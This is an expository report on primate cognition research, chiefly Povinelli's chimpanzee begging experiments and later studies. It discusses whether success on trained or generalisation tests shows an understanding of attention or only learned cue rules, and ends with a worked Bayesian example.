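# Behavioural tests of understanding after training: what success can and cannot show about a mental model

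## The question: what it means to understand attention

Chimpanzees beg for food by holding out a hand, palm up. With enough practice, a captive chimpanzee can learn to beg from a person whose eyes are uncovered and to pass over a person whose eyes are covered. Psychologists disagree about what the animal has learned. It may understand that one person can see it begging and the other cannot. Or it may have learned that visible eyes go with food, as it might learn that a red lid goes with food, and have no idea that eyes are for seeing. In ordinary cases both explanations predict the same choices, so correct begging, however frequent, can't show which explanation is right.

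Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist, spent nine years testing seven chimpanzees that had been reared together. In *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes of an Evolutionary Experiment*, Povinelli (2001) considered the possibility that the tests themselves had taught the chimpanzees rules that let them behave "exactly as if they were reasoning about seeing". The same problem arises when a teacher coaches an autistic child to pass a test of what other people think, or when a developer trains a language model to answer such tests correctly. Training of this kind shapes behaviour, but success afterwards leaves open whether any understanding lies behind it.

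The begging case is about attention, the inner state of being perceptually directed at something. Attention usually goes with a certain posture of the head and eyes, but it is not the posture itself, since people can face a page with their eyes open and take in nothing.

### Premack and Woodruff's question

The modern debate began when Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the capacity to attribute mental states, such as seeing, knowing and believing, to oneself or others, and to use them to predict behaviour. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. The word does not imply that a chimpanzee reflects on psychology as a scholar would. Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee attributes mental states to others at all, not whether its theory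 is accurate or complete.

Their evidence came from Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She mostly chose correctly, and Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she saw the person as wanting the bananas. But they granted that the first experiment could not rule out that Sarah had simply recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it.

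Premack and Woodruff's plans for later tests give a better idea of what a concept of a mental state would do for an animal. To find out whether Sarah could tell knowing from guessing, they proposed to show her a rat dithering at a fork and later choosing without hesitation; a person predicting the colour of marbles drawn from an opaque urn and then from a clear one; and a judge naming a face after a glimpse or after a long look. The dithering rat, the opaque urn and the brief glimpse have hardly any visible features in common, but each involves guessing. An animal that could sort new examples correctly would seem to be keeping track of something it could not directly see in any of them.

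Premack and Woodruff expected the answer to be yes. They thought that attributing wants and beliefs was primitive, while describing behaviour without them had to be learned, and they concluded half-seriously that the ape "is not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist". Later reviews disagreed about the evidence. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed twenty years of studies and found no convincing evidence that any nonhuman primate attributes mental states. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perception and knowledge of others, but none at that time that they understand false beliefs.

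### Al and Bert

Heyes uses two imaginary apes to explain what a chimpanzee would have to do to count as understanding that another one sees. Al is watching Bert, and a predator is nearby. It is daylight, Bert's eyes are open, and nothing blocks the line between them and the predator. Al infers from these conditions that Bert sees the predator. Al treats this seeing as a further fact about Bert, distinct from the conditions themselves, that explains why Bert runs away.

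Suppose a third ape is beside Al. It notices the same daylight, eyes and clear line, and it also expects Bert to run, because in its experience animals in that position do. Both apes rely entirely on what they can observe, and both predict correctly. They differ only in that Al adds a further fact between the observation and the prediction, and the third ape does not.

Al has a mental model, which is an internal representation of an unobservable state, used to infer what follows from that state across different situations. The idea is older than the ape debate. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events, as the introductory article *What are mental models?* recounts. The third ape has a cue rule, which is a learned or evolved rule that links observable features directly to a response or an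 expected behaviour. Two examples are "beg from the person whose eyes are visible" and "an animal with a clear line to a predator will run".

A mental model is attractive because an animal can use one representation for many tasks. If Al represents Bert as seeing things, the same idea should help Al hide food from Bert, show Bert something, or work out what has just startled him. An ape with cue rules could do all of this too, but it might need a separate rule for each task. *Snipping or Editing?*, which discusses simplicity arguments in the debate, reports that advocates of chimpanzee mind-reading emphasise this difference and prefer one hypothesis that unifies many behaviours to a list of rules. Their argument is a reason to look for evidence across several kinds of task, but it does not show whether a particular ape has a mental model or cue rules, since an animal may well have a long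 list of rules.

The other ape may be clever too, because cue rules can be abstract and an animal can reason with them. Heyes insists that an ape might have general concepts of "upright" and "supine", represent them symbolically and draw inferences from them, and still have no concept of any mental state. Similarly, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, finds it plausible that many animals have a purely physical notion of line of sight, built from nearness and the absence of objects in between. This report uses "line of gaze" for that notion, meaning the unobstructed straight line between an agent's open eyes and an object. An animal could plan an elaborate manoeuvre to keep food out of a rival's line of gaze without ever thinking about the rival's mind.

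Asking whether the animal learned what it knows doesn't help much either. Heyes points out that the theory-of-mind hypothesis is about *what* an animal represents, whereas theories of learning are mainly about *how* animals acquire what they represent. Al might have built up a concept of seeing through long experience, and the other ape's rule might have evolved rather than been learned. So a chimpanzee's need for training before it begged correctly does not by itself prove that it learned only a cue rule. The training might have taught it about seeing, or taught it that something it already knew about seeing was relevant to begging from people behind a panel.

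Some psychologists deny that there is a real question here. William Baum, in a reply printed with Heyes's article, compares it to asking whether the chimpanzee has a soul, and says that children too must learn from observable cues, since the only alternative is telepathy. His remark about cues is true but compatible with Heyes's distinction, since Al also works from cues. The comparison with the soul is a more basic objection, because Heyes assumes that mental states, and concepts of mental states, are real and help to cause behaviour in human adults, and then asks whether the same holds for other primates. Someone who rejects that assumption for humans will see no real question about Al.

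### Gaze without attention

Much of the confusion about whether apes and infants understand attention comes from failing to distinguish three abilities: responding to gaze, predicting behaviour from gaze, and representing attention as an inner state.

Responding to gaze is extremely widespread. Predatory birds are less likely to eat butterflies with eye-like spots on their wings, though few people would conclude that the bird thinks it has been seen. Human infants begin to follow another person's gaze in their first year and do it reliably by eighteen months. Chimpanzees do it too, even when only the eyes move. Psychologists disagree about what gaze following involves. Povinelli reports that Simon Baron-Cohen takes it as direct evidence that infants are aware of a psychological link between themselves and the other person, while more cautious researchers suggest reflexes or learned associations.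 On the simplest account, the other's head and eyes work like an arrow. The follower looks in that direction until it notices something new, so two animals can end up looking at the same leopard without either having represented the other's attention.

Predicting behaviour from gaze requires more than turning one's head. A low-ranking chimpanzee might learn that a dominant animal facing a piece of fruit is about to take it, and go for another piece. The chimpanzee is using gaze as a sign of what will happen next. Its prediction may be subtle and useful, but it is still about behaviour, and the ape next to Al does this sort of thing well. Anticipating others from their behaviour and surroundings, without attributing mental states to them, is usually called behaviour-reading.

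Representing attention means treating another individual as connected to an object by something more than the direction of their eyes. The developmental psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello argue in *Level 1 perspective-taking at 24 months of age* (2006) that following a gaze does not require this, because the child need only try to look at whatever the adult is already looking at. To understand a perspective, they argue, the child must specify what the other person sees from a viewpoint that is not the child's own. They maintain this even though infants of twelve to fifteen months already take some account of screens, blindfolds and closed eyes when they follow a gaze.

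Understanding attention also requires less than understanding knowledge. A four-year-old who watches someone look into a box assumes that this person now knows what is inside, but does not assume this of someone who only touched the box. Three-year-olds in such tests seem unaware of the difference. Povinelli nonetheless thinks they understand seeing as attention. In his view, they realise that a person looking at a thing is subjectively connected to it, even if they do not yet realise that looking gives the person knowledge. An ape could in principle be in the same position, in which case its failure on a test about who knows where the food is would be little evidence about whether it understands who is looking.

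### Flavell's two levels

The developmental psychologist John Flavell further divided the understanding of seeing into two levels, a distinction that ape researchers have borrowed. At Level 1, a child understands that another person may not see an object that the child sees, for instance because a barrier is in the way. At Level 2, the child understands that the same object can look different to two people who both see it. Moll and Tomasello describe Level 1 as concerning *what* we see and Level 2 as concerning *how* we see it.

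The standard illustration is a picture of a turtle lying flat on a table between a child and an adult. From the child's side the turtle stands on its feet, and from the adult's side it is upside down. A three-year-old knows that the adult can see the turtle, but not when a hand covers the adult's eyes, which is Level 1 understanding. Children younger than about four or five generally get it wrong when asked how the turtle looks to the adult, as Moll and Meltzoff (2011) recount in *How Does It Look?*.

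The age at which children pass depends a good deal on the test. For Level 1, Moll and Tomasello had an adult search for a toy when one toy was in plain view and only the child could see another. Two-year-olds tended to hand over the hidden toy, but eighteen-month-olds did not. For Level 2, Moll and Meltzoff replaced the turtle with coloured filters, so that one of two identical blue pictures looked green to the adult. Children who had just turned three could usually pick out "the green one". Yet Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012) noted that many studies had replicated the failure of children under about four or five at Level 2. A child's failure may therefore reflect the task as much as the child's understanding, and the same caution applies to apes.

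The chimpanzee's begging problem is at Level 1, because the animal needs to grasp only whether a person can see it. Two-year-olds can do this, which makes the comparison with apes fair. But results at Level 1 are hard to interpret, because the line of gaze nearly always gives the right answer: a person sees an object unless something blocks the line. At Level 2 the line of gaze is not enough, since both people have a clear line to the turtle but it looks upside down to only one of them.

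### Training, tests and what they leave open

In a typical training procedure, the animal makes the same kind of choice many times. It gets a piece of fruit when it begs from the person with uncovered eyes and nothing when it begs from the other person, and over many trials it comes to make the rewarded choice more often. The rewards show the animal which choice brings fruit but not why, so any feature that always accompanies the right choice will work equally well as a guide. If the person who can see is also always the person whose face is visible, an animal that follows the rule "choose the visible face" will get exactly as much fruit as one that follows the rule "choose the one who can see me".

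Experimenters therefore follow training with a generalisation test, or transfer test, which uses new kinds of cases to find out what the subject learned. An animal trained with blindfolds might then choose between two people, one holding a cardboard screen in front of her face and the other holding one beside her face. If the animal learned only to avoid blindfolds, it should choose at random. Choosing correctly would rule out that explanation, but the animal might still be following the rule "choose the visible face".

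If the animal gets fruit for the correct choice during the test, the test becomes more training, and after a few trials one can no longer tell what the animal brought to the test from what it learned there. Probe trials, occasional test trials whose reward does not depend on the correct choice, are meant to prevent this. In the design Heyes proposes, they are scattered among ordinary trials, which continue as before. The animal gets a reward on either every probe trial or none, whichever option it picks, so it cannot learn from them which option is right. Povinelli uses the term more loosely, for any rare test trial placed among easy ones, and tried to limit learning by keeping such trials few.

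Even a well-run test can produce evidence that fits two or more incompatible hypotheses, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. You can be sure that this person did not buy six oranges, but you cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, the begging chimpanzee's record rules out some hypotheses, such as that the animal chooses at random or always prefers the person on the left, but it fits both an animal that understands seeing and one that follows a rule about eyes.

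A look in the bag would settle the shopper's case. Philosophers distinguish cases where the evidence so far is insufficient from cases where all possible evidence would be, and researchers disagree about which describes the chimpanzee's case. Some argue that no behavioural test could ever distinguish an ape that reads minds from one that reads behaviour. Heyes allowed in 1998 that this was conceivable but thought it premature to conclude it, because hardly anyone had yet run an experiment designed to tell the two apart.

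## Chimpanzees that learned to beg from the person who could see them

Povinelli and his colleague Timothy Eddy at least made a serious attempt at such an experiment. *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996) reports fifteen studies with young chimpanzees and preschool children. They wanted to know whether a chimpanzee understands that seeing connects an individual to something in the world. They also wanted to distinguish animals that responded correctly from the start from those that learned to during the test. Earlier studies had typically used one to four animals of very different ages, but Povinelli and Eddy used six or seven chimpanzees in every study, all born within eight months of one another.

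### The begging routine

Povinelli chose the seven chimpanzees when they were two years old, from a nursery where human caretakers had reared them together. Their new compound had a testing room attached. One animal at a time waited outside until a shuttle door opened, then came in and faced the experimenters through a clear plastic panel with holes. To beg for food, it had to reach through a hole, so there was little doubt about whom it was begging from.

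Chimpanzees readily beg from people who walk past with food, so nobody had to teach them the gesture, but they did have to learn the routine. One familiar person stood or sat on the left or the right, and the chimpanzee got praise and food for reaching through the hole in front of that person. All seven chimpanzees soon did this reliably.

Then the chimpanzee came in and found two people, only one of whom could see it. The experimenters based the people's postures on the animals' own games. The young chimpanzees liked to put plastic buckets over their heads and wander round the compound until they bumped into something, occasionally lifting the bucket to peek. They also covered their eyes with bowls, sacks and their hands. So in one condition, one person had a bucket over her head and the other had a bucket on her shoulder. In another, one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore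 it over her mouth. In a third, one person covered her eyes with her hands, and in a fourth, one faced the chimpanzee while the other turned her back. Each session had ten trials, eight easy ones with a single person and two with a pair.

On the easy trials the chimpanzees reached through the right hole 98 per cent of the time. On the trials with blindfolds, buckets and covered eyes, they came in, paused as if they had noticed something unusual, and then begged from the person who could see them only about half the time, as they would have by guessing. When one person had her back turned, however, they preferred the person facing them from the first trial.

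Results at chance need careful interpretation because Povinelli typically gave each animal only four test trials in an experiment. Seven animals making four choices each produce 28 choices, and pure guessing would usually yield between 9 and 19 correct. Chimpanzees that understood the problem slightly, and chose correctly 60 per cent of the time, would probably have looked as if they were guessing. A single result at chance is therefore weak evidence, but several such results across different conditions, with immediate success in another, are harder to attribute to bad luck.

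### Fronts, faces and eyes

The chimpanzees' success with the turned back had two possible explanations. A turned back may be the most obvious case of not seeing. Or the training may have produced this success by accident, since they had spent many trials finding a person who faced forward and reaching through the hole in front of her.

To decide between these explanations, both experimenters turned their backs, and one looked over her shoulder at the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees see this posture every day, when they walk up to a group and one of the others turns to look. A chimpanzee that understood seeing should beg from the person who was looking, while one that searched for a forward-facing body would find none and have to guess. The chimpanzees guessed, which Povinelli had thought implausible, though they still did well when one person faced them. The result also answered the suspicion that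 they had thought people were peeking out from under the buckets and blindfolds, because here one person was looking at them openly and they still did not favour her.

The next condition used cardboard screens. The experimenters first played with the screens in front of the chimpanzees and let the animals handle them. Even so, the chimpanzees begged just as often from a person whose face was behind a screen as from one who could see them. But they got food for correct choices, and after several more experiments they reliably chose the person who could see them. They then chose correctly when one person looked over her shoulder, which they had failed to do before.

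The chimpanzees carried over what they had learned to a posture with no screen in it. This may reflect progress towards understanding seeing, but the rule "choose the visible face" would have worked just as well in both conditions.

The blindfolds could separate the two explanations, because a blindfold over the mouth hides as much of the face as one over the eyes. Povinelli therefore went back to the original conditions. If the chimpanzees now understood seeing, they should do well on all of them. They guessed with the blindfolds but did well on the rest, as expected if they were looking for a face.

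In a further test, both people's faces and eyes were visible, but one looked towards the chimpanzee while the other gazed at a spot above and behind it. The chimpanzees followed the distracted person's gaze to the corner of the ceiling, turned back, and begged from her as often as from the person looking at them. They had clearly noticed where she was looking, but did not seem to take it as a reason to beg from the other person instead.

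The last and subtlest choice was between a person with open eyes and one with closed eyes. The chimpanzees again guessed at first and improved after a number of trials. When Povinelli then arranged the people so that the eye cue and the face cue indicated different people, the chimpanzees relied more on the face.

Povinelli inferred from these results that the chimpanzees followed an ordered set of rules. Under these rules, a chimpanzee begs from the person whose front is towards it. If that does not settle the choice, it begs from the person whose face is visible, and if that does not settle it either, from the one whose eyes are visible. The rules give the following answers for particular pairs of people.

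| The two people | First feature that differs | Whom the rules pick |
|---|---|---|
| One faces the chimpanzee, one has her back turned | Front | The one who can see |
| Both face it, one has her face behind a screen | Face | The one who can see |
| Both have their backs turned, one looks over her shoulder | Face | The one who can see |
| Both face it, one has her eyes closed | Eyes | The one who can see |
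| Both face it with open eyes, one gazes at the ceiling | None | Either |
| One faces it with closed eyes, one has her back turned but looks over her shoulder | Front | The one who cannot see |

An animal that understood seeing and applied that understanding in this test would choose correctly in every row. After training, the chimpanzees' choices matched the rules in the first five rows, including the row where the rules give no reason to prefer either person. They were not tested with the pair in the last row until they were adolescents.

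### Young children on the same test

Povinelli worried that the test might require an understanding that seeing leads to knowing, which children acquire at about four, or that it might measure something unrelated to seeing. Other laboratories had found that children begin to understand seeing as attention by about two and a half. If the begging test measured this understanding, children of two and a half or three should do well on it.

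The experimenters spent three to five weeks training two-, three- and four-year-olds to gesture to familiar adults for stickers. They then tested whether the children would gesture to an adult who could see them rather than one who was behind a screen, had covered eyes or had turned away. The children, including most of the youngest, chose correctly in most or all of the conditions from their first trial. Povinelli (2004), in *Of apes & men*, adds that even two-year-olds chose correctly in the blindfold test.

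These results show that a child with an ordinary two-year-old's grasp of seeing can pass the test. They are weaker evidence about how the children passed it. Two-year-olds have had a lot of practice with human eyes, and a rule such as "ask the person whose eyes are showing" would have produced the same gestures. Povinelli remarks that the children's first trials were more like the apes' final trials than the apes' first ones. So the comparison shows that the two species differed greatly at the start of the test, but the children's correct choices don't prove understanding any more than the chimpanzees' later ones do.

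### Retests at seven and at nine

Povinelli still could not rule out that the chimpanzees had developed a concept of seeing during all those trials. Thirteen months later he gave them some of the conditions they had learned best, including the screens and the buckets. They were guessing again, and they started choosing the right person more often than chance only after 48 trials of the screens condition in close succession.

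Povinelli found this telling, since he could hardly imagine the children forgetting after a year that someone with a bucket over their head can't see. He may be right about the children, but an animal could know what eyes are for and still forget that this task depended on them. The chimpanzees had also taken part in many other studies of attention during the year, and Povinelli grants that these may have interfered with what they had learned.

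*A longitudinal investigation of chimpanzees' understanding of visual perception* (Reaux, Theall and Povinelli, 1999) reports a better test, a set of four more experiments with the same seven chimpanzees when they were eight to nine years old. The chimpanzees again began by choosing at random. This time the experimenters deliberately trained them. They relearned many of the problems within about sixteen trials, and some learned to solve all of them.

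Several animals now did extremely well on two of the choices, open against closed eyes and the look over the shoulder. The experimenters then paired the incorrect person from the first choice with the correct person from the second, so a chimpanzee came in to find one person facing it with her eyes closed and another with her back turned, looking at it over her shoulder. If the training had taught the animals about seeing, they should beg from the person looking over her shoulder. If it had taught them the ordered rules, they should beg from the person with closed eyes, because those rules put facing forward first. They begged from the person with closed eyes on every trial, while continuing to do very well on the two original choices.

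This result is the best single piece of evidence in the series because the rules predicted a consistent mistake, and the chimpanzees made it. In most of the earlier tests, the rules predicted guessing, which an animal may also do because it is confused, bored or distracted. Reaux and colleagues concluded that even the most adept animals relied on rules about fronts, faces and eyes, and that their understanding of seeing had not developed between five and nine years of age.

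The result shows what guided the chimpanzees' choices in this routine, but not that they had no concept of seeing. By then, they had years of experience of getting food by reaching towards a person who faced forward. A chimpanzee could have known that the woman with closed eyes could not see it and still begged from her, because forward-facing people had given it food before. Ruling this out would require finding that the animals also ignore what others see in situations where nobody had rewarded them for attending to posture.

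### Two models of gaze following

Gaze following was an obvious thing to test, and the results were a problem for Povinelli. In his first experiments, a chimpanzee begged from a single person, who usually handed over the fruit at once. On occasional trials, the person first looked for five seconds at a point above and behind the chimpanzee, either turning her whole head or moving only her eyes. On control trials, she looked at the chimpanzee for five seconds instead. The chimpanzees almost never glanced up behind themselves on the control trials, but they did when she turned her head, and even when she moved only her eyes.

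Povinelli describes two explanations of such behaviour. On the "low-level" model, a chimpanzee reasons about what others do but has no concept of attention, and it simply follows the line of another's head and eyes. On the "high-level" model, it has a concept of attention, and it looks where the other is looking because it thinks the other is attending to something there.

An opaque partition should distinguish a chimpanzee that understands seeing from one that merely follows a line of gaze. When a person looks at the side of the partition hidden from the chimpanzee, the first should know that the person can't see through it, and should go and look at that side. The second should look past the partition to the wall behind itself. Povinelli and Eddy covered half of the plastic panel and had an experimenter lean over and glance at the hidden side of the covering. The chimpanzees looked round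 the partition on the first two trials and only gradually stopped, although they found nothing there to reward them. They hardly ever looked when the experimenter made irrelevant movements instead.

The high-level model made the right prediction in the barrier experiment, after more than a dozen begging experiments had favoured the low-level model. Povinelli then revised the low-level model. He suggested that chimpanzees, who follow gaze all the time, may learn from long experience that when a gaze meets a barrier, the space beyond it is not worth searching. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result and acknowledged that he had not yet tested it, so the barrier experiment can't count as evidence for it.

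The findings could also be reconciled if the begging test was too demanding because it required a chimpanzee to compare two people's views, or to think of itself as something that others look at. Povinelli, Bierschwale and Cech (1999), in *Comprehension of seeing as a referential act in young children*, therefore used a test based on gaze following, with one person and two cups. They first trained the chimpanzees to choose the cup to which an experimenter pointed. On probe trials she instead turned her head towards the correct cup or moved only her eyes. In one experiment she held still while the chimpanzee chose, and in another she looked back and forth between the chimpanzee and the cup. Three-year-old children also did a version of the task.

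According to Povinelli, the most informative comparison was between trials on which the experimenter looked at the correct cup and trials on which she looked at a point above it. Someone looking above a cup is not attending to it. A subject that understands this should use her gaze on the first kind of trial and choose at random on the second, even though choosing at random means sometimes missing the food. The three-year-olds did this. The chimpanzees went to the side that the experimenter's face was turned to and chose the nearest cup, whether she was looking at it or above it.

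The chimpanzees did notice whether the experimenter was gazing at the cup or above it. They turned to look above and behind themselves on over 71 per cent of the trials on which she gazed above it, against 16 per cent of those on which she gazed at it. Povinelli and colleagues took the results as support for the low-level model. The design has a weakness, though, because on the crucial trials the experimenter always looked above the correct cup, so her head was still turned to the side where the food was. An ape that understood attention might reasonably have used this as a cue, and would have done no better by choosing at random.

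### What Povinelli made of it

In 1996 Povinelli and Eddy thought their findings were consistent with three possibilities. Chimpanzees might develop more slowly than children, so older animals might still understand seeing. They might have a different theory of attention, which is still about minds but ties attention to some behaviour other than the use of the eyes. Or only humans might understand seeing.

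The retests make slow development a less likely explanation, since the animals did no better at nine than at five, though a nine-year-old chimpanzee is still an adolescent. The possibility that chimpanzees have a different theory of attention is much harder to assess, because Povinelli and Eddy did not specify which behaviour a chimpanzee would take as a sign of attention. Until someone does, almost any pattern of begging could be made to fit that explanation.

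Povinelli came to favour the view that only humans have this understanding. By 2004 he and his colleagues had done more than two hundred studies, and he proposed that chimpanzees form many concepts of things they can observe, such as faces, postures and habits, but none of things they can't, such as seeing, believing or physical force. He thought that chimpanzees, like humans, reason about regularities in what others do, so he did not mean that they are stupid or merely react. In his view, human ancestors added a second system, for thinking about minds, to this older one, which would explain why the two species behave so similarly but understand others' behaviour so differently.

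The bucket games seem to count against Povinelli's view, because an animal that blindfolds itself for fun presumably knows something about not seeing. Povinelli compares the games to scratching. An ape scratches an itchy arm because it feels good afterwards, and needs no concept of itching. Likewise, it may put a bucket on its head because the resulting experience is interesting, without any idea that a person under a bucket has the same experience. This explanation is possible, but the begging experiments don't test it directly.

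Povinelli first suspected that the training had taught the chimpanzees to look for someone facing forward rather than someone whose back was turned. He changed his mind after other laboratories also found that chimpanzees prefer to gesture to people who face them. He then suggested that chimpanzees come prepared to make sense of certain postures, because posture is a good sign of what another animal will do next.

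### Apes that beg without training

Many researchers thought the problem lay in the test. Boesch (2020) doubts whether seven captive orphans can represent their species, and others pointed to chimpanzees' success when competing for food. A more specific complaint was that the animals had to choose between two people, which chimpanzees rarely need to do when they beg, and that they needed hundreds of trials before they could take part.

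In *Body orientation and face orientation* (2004), Kaminski, Call and Tomasello removed both features. They tested seven chimpanzees, three bonobos and six orangutans with one person at a time. Two glasses of juice stood out of reach, and for thirty seconds the experimenter only held a posture while an assistant filmed how much the ape did to get her to respond. The ape then got juice however much it had gestured, so the experiment gave it no training in when to gesture.

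The apes gestured much less when she turned her back or left the room. As a group, they did not gesture less when she closed her eyes, although two orangutans behaved differently.

A second experiment varied the direction of the experimenter's body and face separately. When her body was turned towards the apes, they gestured more if her face was too, even in the first two trials. Povinelli's chimpanzees had used the face only after long experience with the test. When her body was turned away, looking back at the apes over her shoulder made no significant difference, which agrees with how Povinelli's untrained chimpanzees had behaved.

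Kaminski and colleagues suggest that a person's body shows an ape whether she is disposed to hand over food, and her face shows whether she can see a gesture. An ape would have no reason to check the face of someone who is not going to give it food. This would also explain the adolescent chimpanzees' consistent mistake, since the woman with closed eyes was facing the right way to give them food. Kaminski and colleagues also argue that an animal could have a concept of seeing tied to the face instead of the eyes, which makes the idea of a different theory of attention somewhat more specific. But an ape that gestures less to an averted face might be following a rule about faces, and their experiment does not exclude that.

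Later studies produced results of both kinds. Tempelmann, Kaminski and Liebal, in *Focus on the essential*, call the findings on which cues matter to chimpanzees "highly inconsistent", since some studies find that the face or eyes matter and others that only body posture does. Call (2001) argued that chimpanzees really know what others see, partly because they tend to use visual gestures when the recipient is looking but show no such tendency with sounds or touches. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes apes that walk round to the front of a person whose back is turned and gesture to her face. An ape could do this because it knows it has to be seen, or because it has learned to beg in front of people.

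There is a similar dispute about pointing. Povinelli trained his chimpanzees to choose the box a caretaker pointed to, then found that they were choosing whichever box was closest to her hand. Children of twenty-six months followed the direction of the point even when the hand was closer to the wrong box. Later work was more favourable to the apes. *The goal of ape pointing*, a study of 1,690 pointing gestures, found that chimpanzees and bonobos adjust their own pointing to whether a person looks in response. MacLean and Hare (2012) tested whether 74 chimpanzees and 39 bonobos could work out what a person was attending to, and their results went against the view that only humans can do this.

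The newest criticism that the tests are unnatural concerns the apes' attention. *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (2026) proposes that chimpanzees searching for food adopt a "foraging mindset" and stop paying attention to anyone who is not a competitor. The experimenters called the animal by name and made food grunts while pointing, with the arm crossing the body so that the hand was not much nearer to one option. The chimpanzees then followed the pointing. If the proposal is right, some of the earlier failures may show only that the apes were not paying attention to the person.

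*Now you see me, now you don't* (Hostetter, Russell and colleagues, 2007) is by far the largest of the begging studies, with 116 chimpanzees aged from 6 to 50. An experimenter knelt in front of the cage with a banana for a minute and kept her eyes open, closed them, covered them with a hand, or covered her mouth with a hand. Each chimpanzee was tested once in each condition and got the banana afterwards whatever it had done. The chimpanzees made an average of 4.07 hand gestures when her eyes were open and 2.91 when they were closed. They made an average of 4.02 when her hand covered her mouth and 2.83 when it covered her eyes.

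The chimpanzees vocalised more when the experimenter closed her eyes, 4.11 times on average against 2.61, as if trying to get her attention. If they had learned only that begging works better when eyes are visible, they should have done less of everything when the eyes were hidden. But they did not vocalise more when she covered her eyes with her hand, and they did not bang, clap or spit more in either case. There is therefore good evidence that they cut down on visual gestures in particular, but only patchy evidence that they switched to sound.

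Hostetter and colleagues accept that the chimpanzees might have learned that visible gestures work when eyes are visible. They doubt that the animals learned this from people, because a captive chimpanzee rarely meets a person who faces it with closed eyes, and because neither older chimpanzees nor those reared by humans showed a stronger effect. They think the chimpanzees may have learned it from one another.

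Hostetter and colleagues explain Povinelli's results by arguing that weeks of training may turn begging into something like pressing a lever. The chimpanzee then puts its hand through a hole because that has produced food, and no longer means to communicate with the person, so it has no reason to consider whether that person can see. When the experimenter changes the postures, it can only guess at the new rule. The children's success partly counters this argument, since they had weeks of training too, but they were dealing with adults of their own species and may have understood from the start that they were asking for something. Hostetter and colleagues concede that their own more natural method is worse at ruling out other explanations. Povinelli knew what his chimpanzees had been rewarded for in the testing room, but nobody has a record of what Hostetter's 116 adult chimpanzees had learned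 about eyes before the test.

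## What success on a generalisation test does and does not show

Even a complete record of an animal's rewards would not show what it had learned from them. Suppose a chimpanzee learns over several hundred trials to beg from a person whose face is visible rather than from one behind a cardboard screen. It then meets two people, one with a bucket over her head and one with a bucket on her shoulder, and begs from the one who can see it. This generalisation from screens to buckets has at least four possible explanations.

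### Four explanations of one success

The chimpanzee may have understood seeing before the training, which would then have taught it only that getting food in this room depends on who can see. An earlier failure would not rule this out. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) points out that both children and machines can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

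The training may instead have given the chimpanzee an understanding of seeing that it lacked before. Or it may have taught the chimpanzee a cue rule, such as "beg from the visible face", that happens to work for buckets as well as screens. The chimpanzee may also have started the bucket test knowing nothing that would help, and worked out the answer during the test from whether it got fruit.

Gradual improvement over many trials fits all of these explanations. Heyes adds that a cue rule, too, may predate the experiment. An animal could already have tended to approach visible eyes but shown this only after it became familiar with the procedure.

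Learning during the test is the easiest explanation to check because an animal that learns from the rewards should start by guessing and then improve, whereas the other explanations allow it to be right from the start. Success on the first few trials is good evidence that the animal did not learn the answer during the test. A poor start is harder to interpret. The animal might understand seeing but not yet know that this kind of bucket is opaque, or it might not be trying. In the begging experiments, eight trials in ten were easy, and Heyes suspects that the chimpanzees may have collected their fruit on those and made little effort on the rest.

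An experimenter can tell whether an animal's understanding came from the training only if she knows what the animal could do beforehand. She could start with an easier test, or look for the same ability in an untrained situation, such as hiding food from a rival. She could also give a second group as much time with the same people and buckets, but hand out the fruit at random. If that group later did equally well, the animals probably only needed to get used to the routine.

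None of these checks can distinguish either kind of understanding from a cue rule. An animal can have a rule before training or learn it during training, and can apply it correctly on the first trial with buckets. Only cases in which the rule and an understanding of seeing lead to different choices can help. The begging studies eventually included one, in which one woman faced the chimpanzee with her eyes closed and the other looked at it over her shoulder. In most new cases the rule and the understanding lead to the same choice, so success shows little about which one the animal is using.

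### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is used to work out how far a result should change one's mind, given how likely the result was under each explanation. In an invented example, 20 of 100 chimpanzees understand seeing and the other 80 follow various cue rules, so the prior probability that any one of them understands is 0.2. They all take a test that requires a run of correct choices, which makes it hard to pass by guessing. An animal that understands passes with probability 0.9, since it may still make mistakes.

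Before any training, few of the animals' cue rules happen to fit the test, so an animal without understanding passes with probability 0.1. Then 18 of the 20 that understand will pass, and so will 8 of the other 80. If all one knows about a chimpanzee is that it passed, the probability that it understands is 18 out of 26:

P(understands, given that it passes) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

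Training all the chimpanzees first could give most of them a rule broad enough for the test and raise the 0.1 to 0.85. The same 18 animals would then pass, along with 68 of the others, and the probability would fall to 18 out of 86, or about 0.21. Exactly the same choices by a chimpanzee would therefore raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.69 without the training, but hardly change it after the training.

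Failing the test after training also means little, because 2 of the 20 animals that understand fail it, along with 12 of those that don't. Giving more tests of the same kind doesn't help much either. Even if each pass were independent evidence, ten in a row would raise the probability that an animal understands to only about 0.31, and the passes wouldn't really be independent, since one rule can produce all ten.

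The training might have created understanding in some of the animals. If it did so in 20 of the 80, then 40 chimpanzees now understand, and the probability after a pass is about 0.41. But almost all of that increase comes from the assumption about the training, because the test raises the probability only from 0.40 to 0.41.

A test becomes informative again when a known rule leads to the wrong choice. Suppose that, of the 86 chimpanzees that passed, the 68 without understanding all follow the ordered rules that Povinelli inferred, looking for a front, then a face, then eyes. All 86 are then given a choice between the woman with closed eyes and the woman looking over her shoulder. The rules favour the woman with closed eyes, so perhaps only 5 per cent of the 68 would choose correctly often enough to pass, against 90 per cent of the 18 that understand. The probability that a chimpanzee which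 passes this test understands would be about 0.83.

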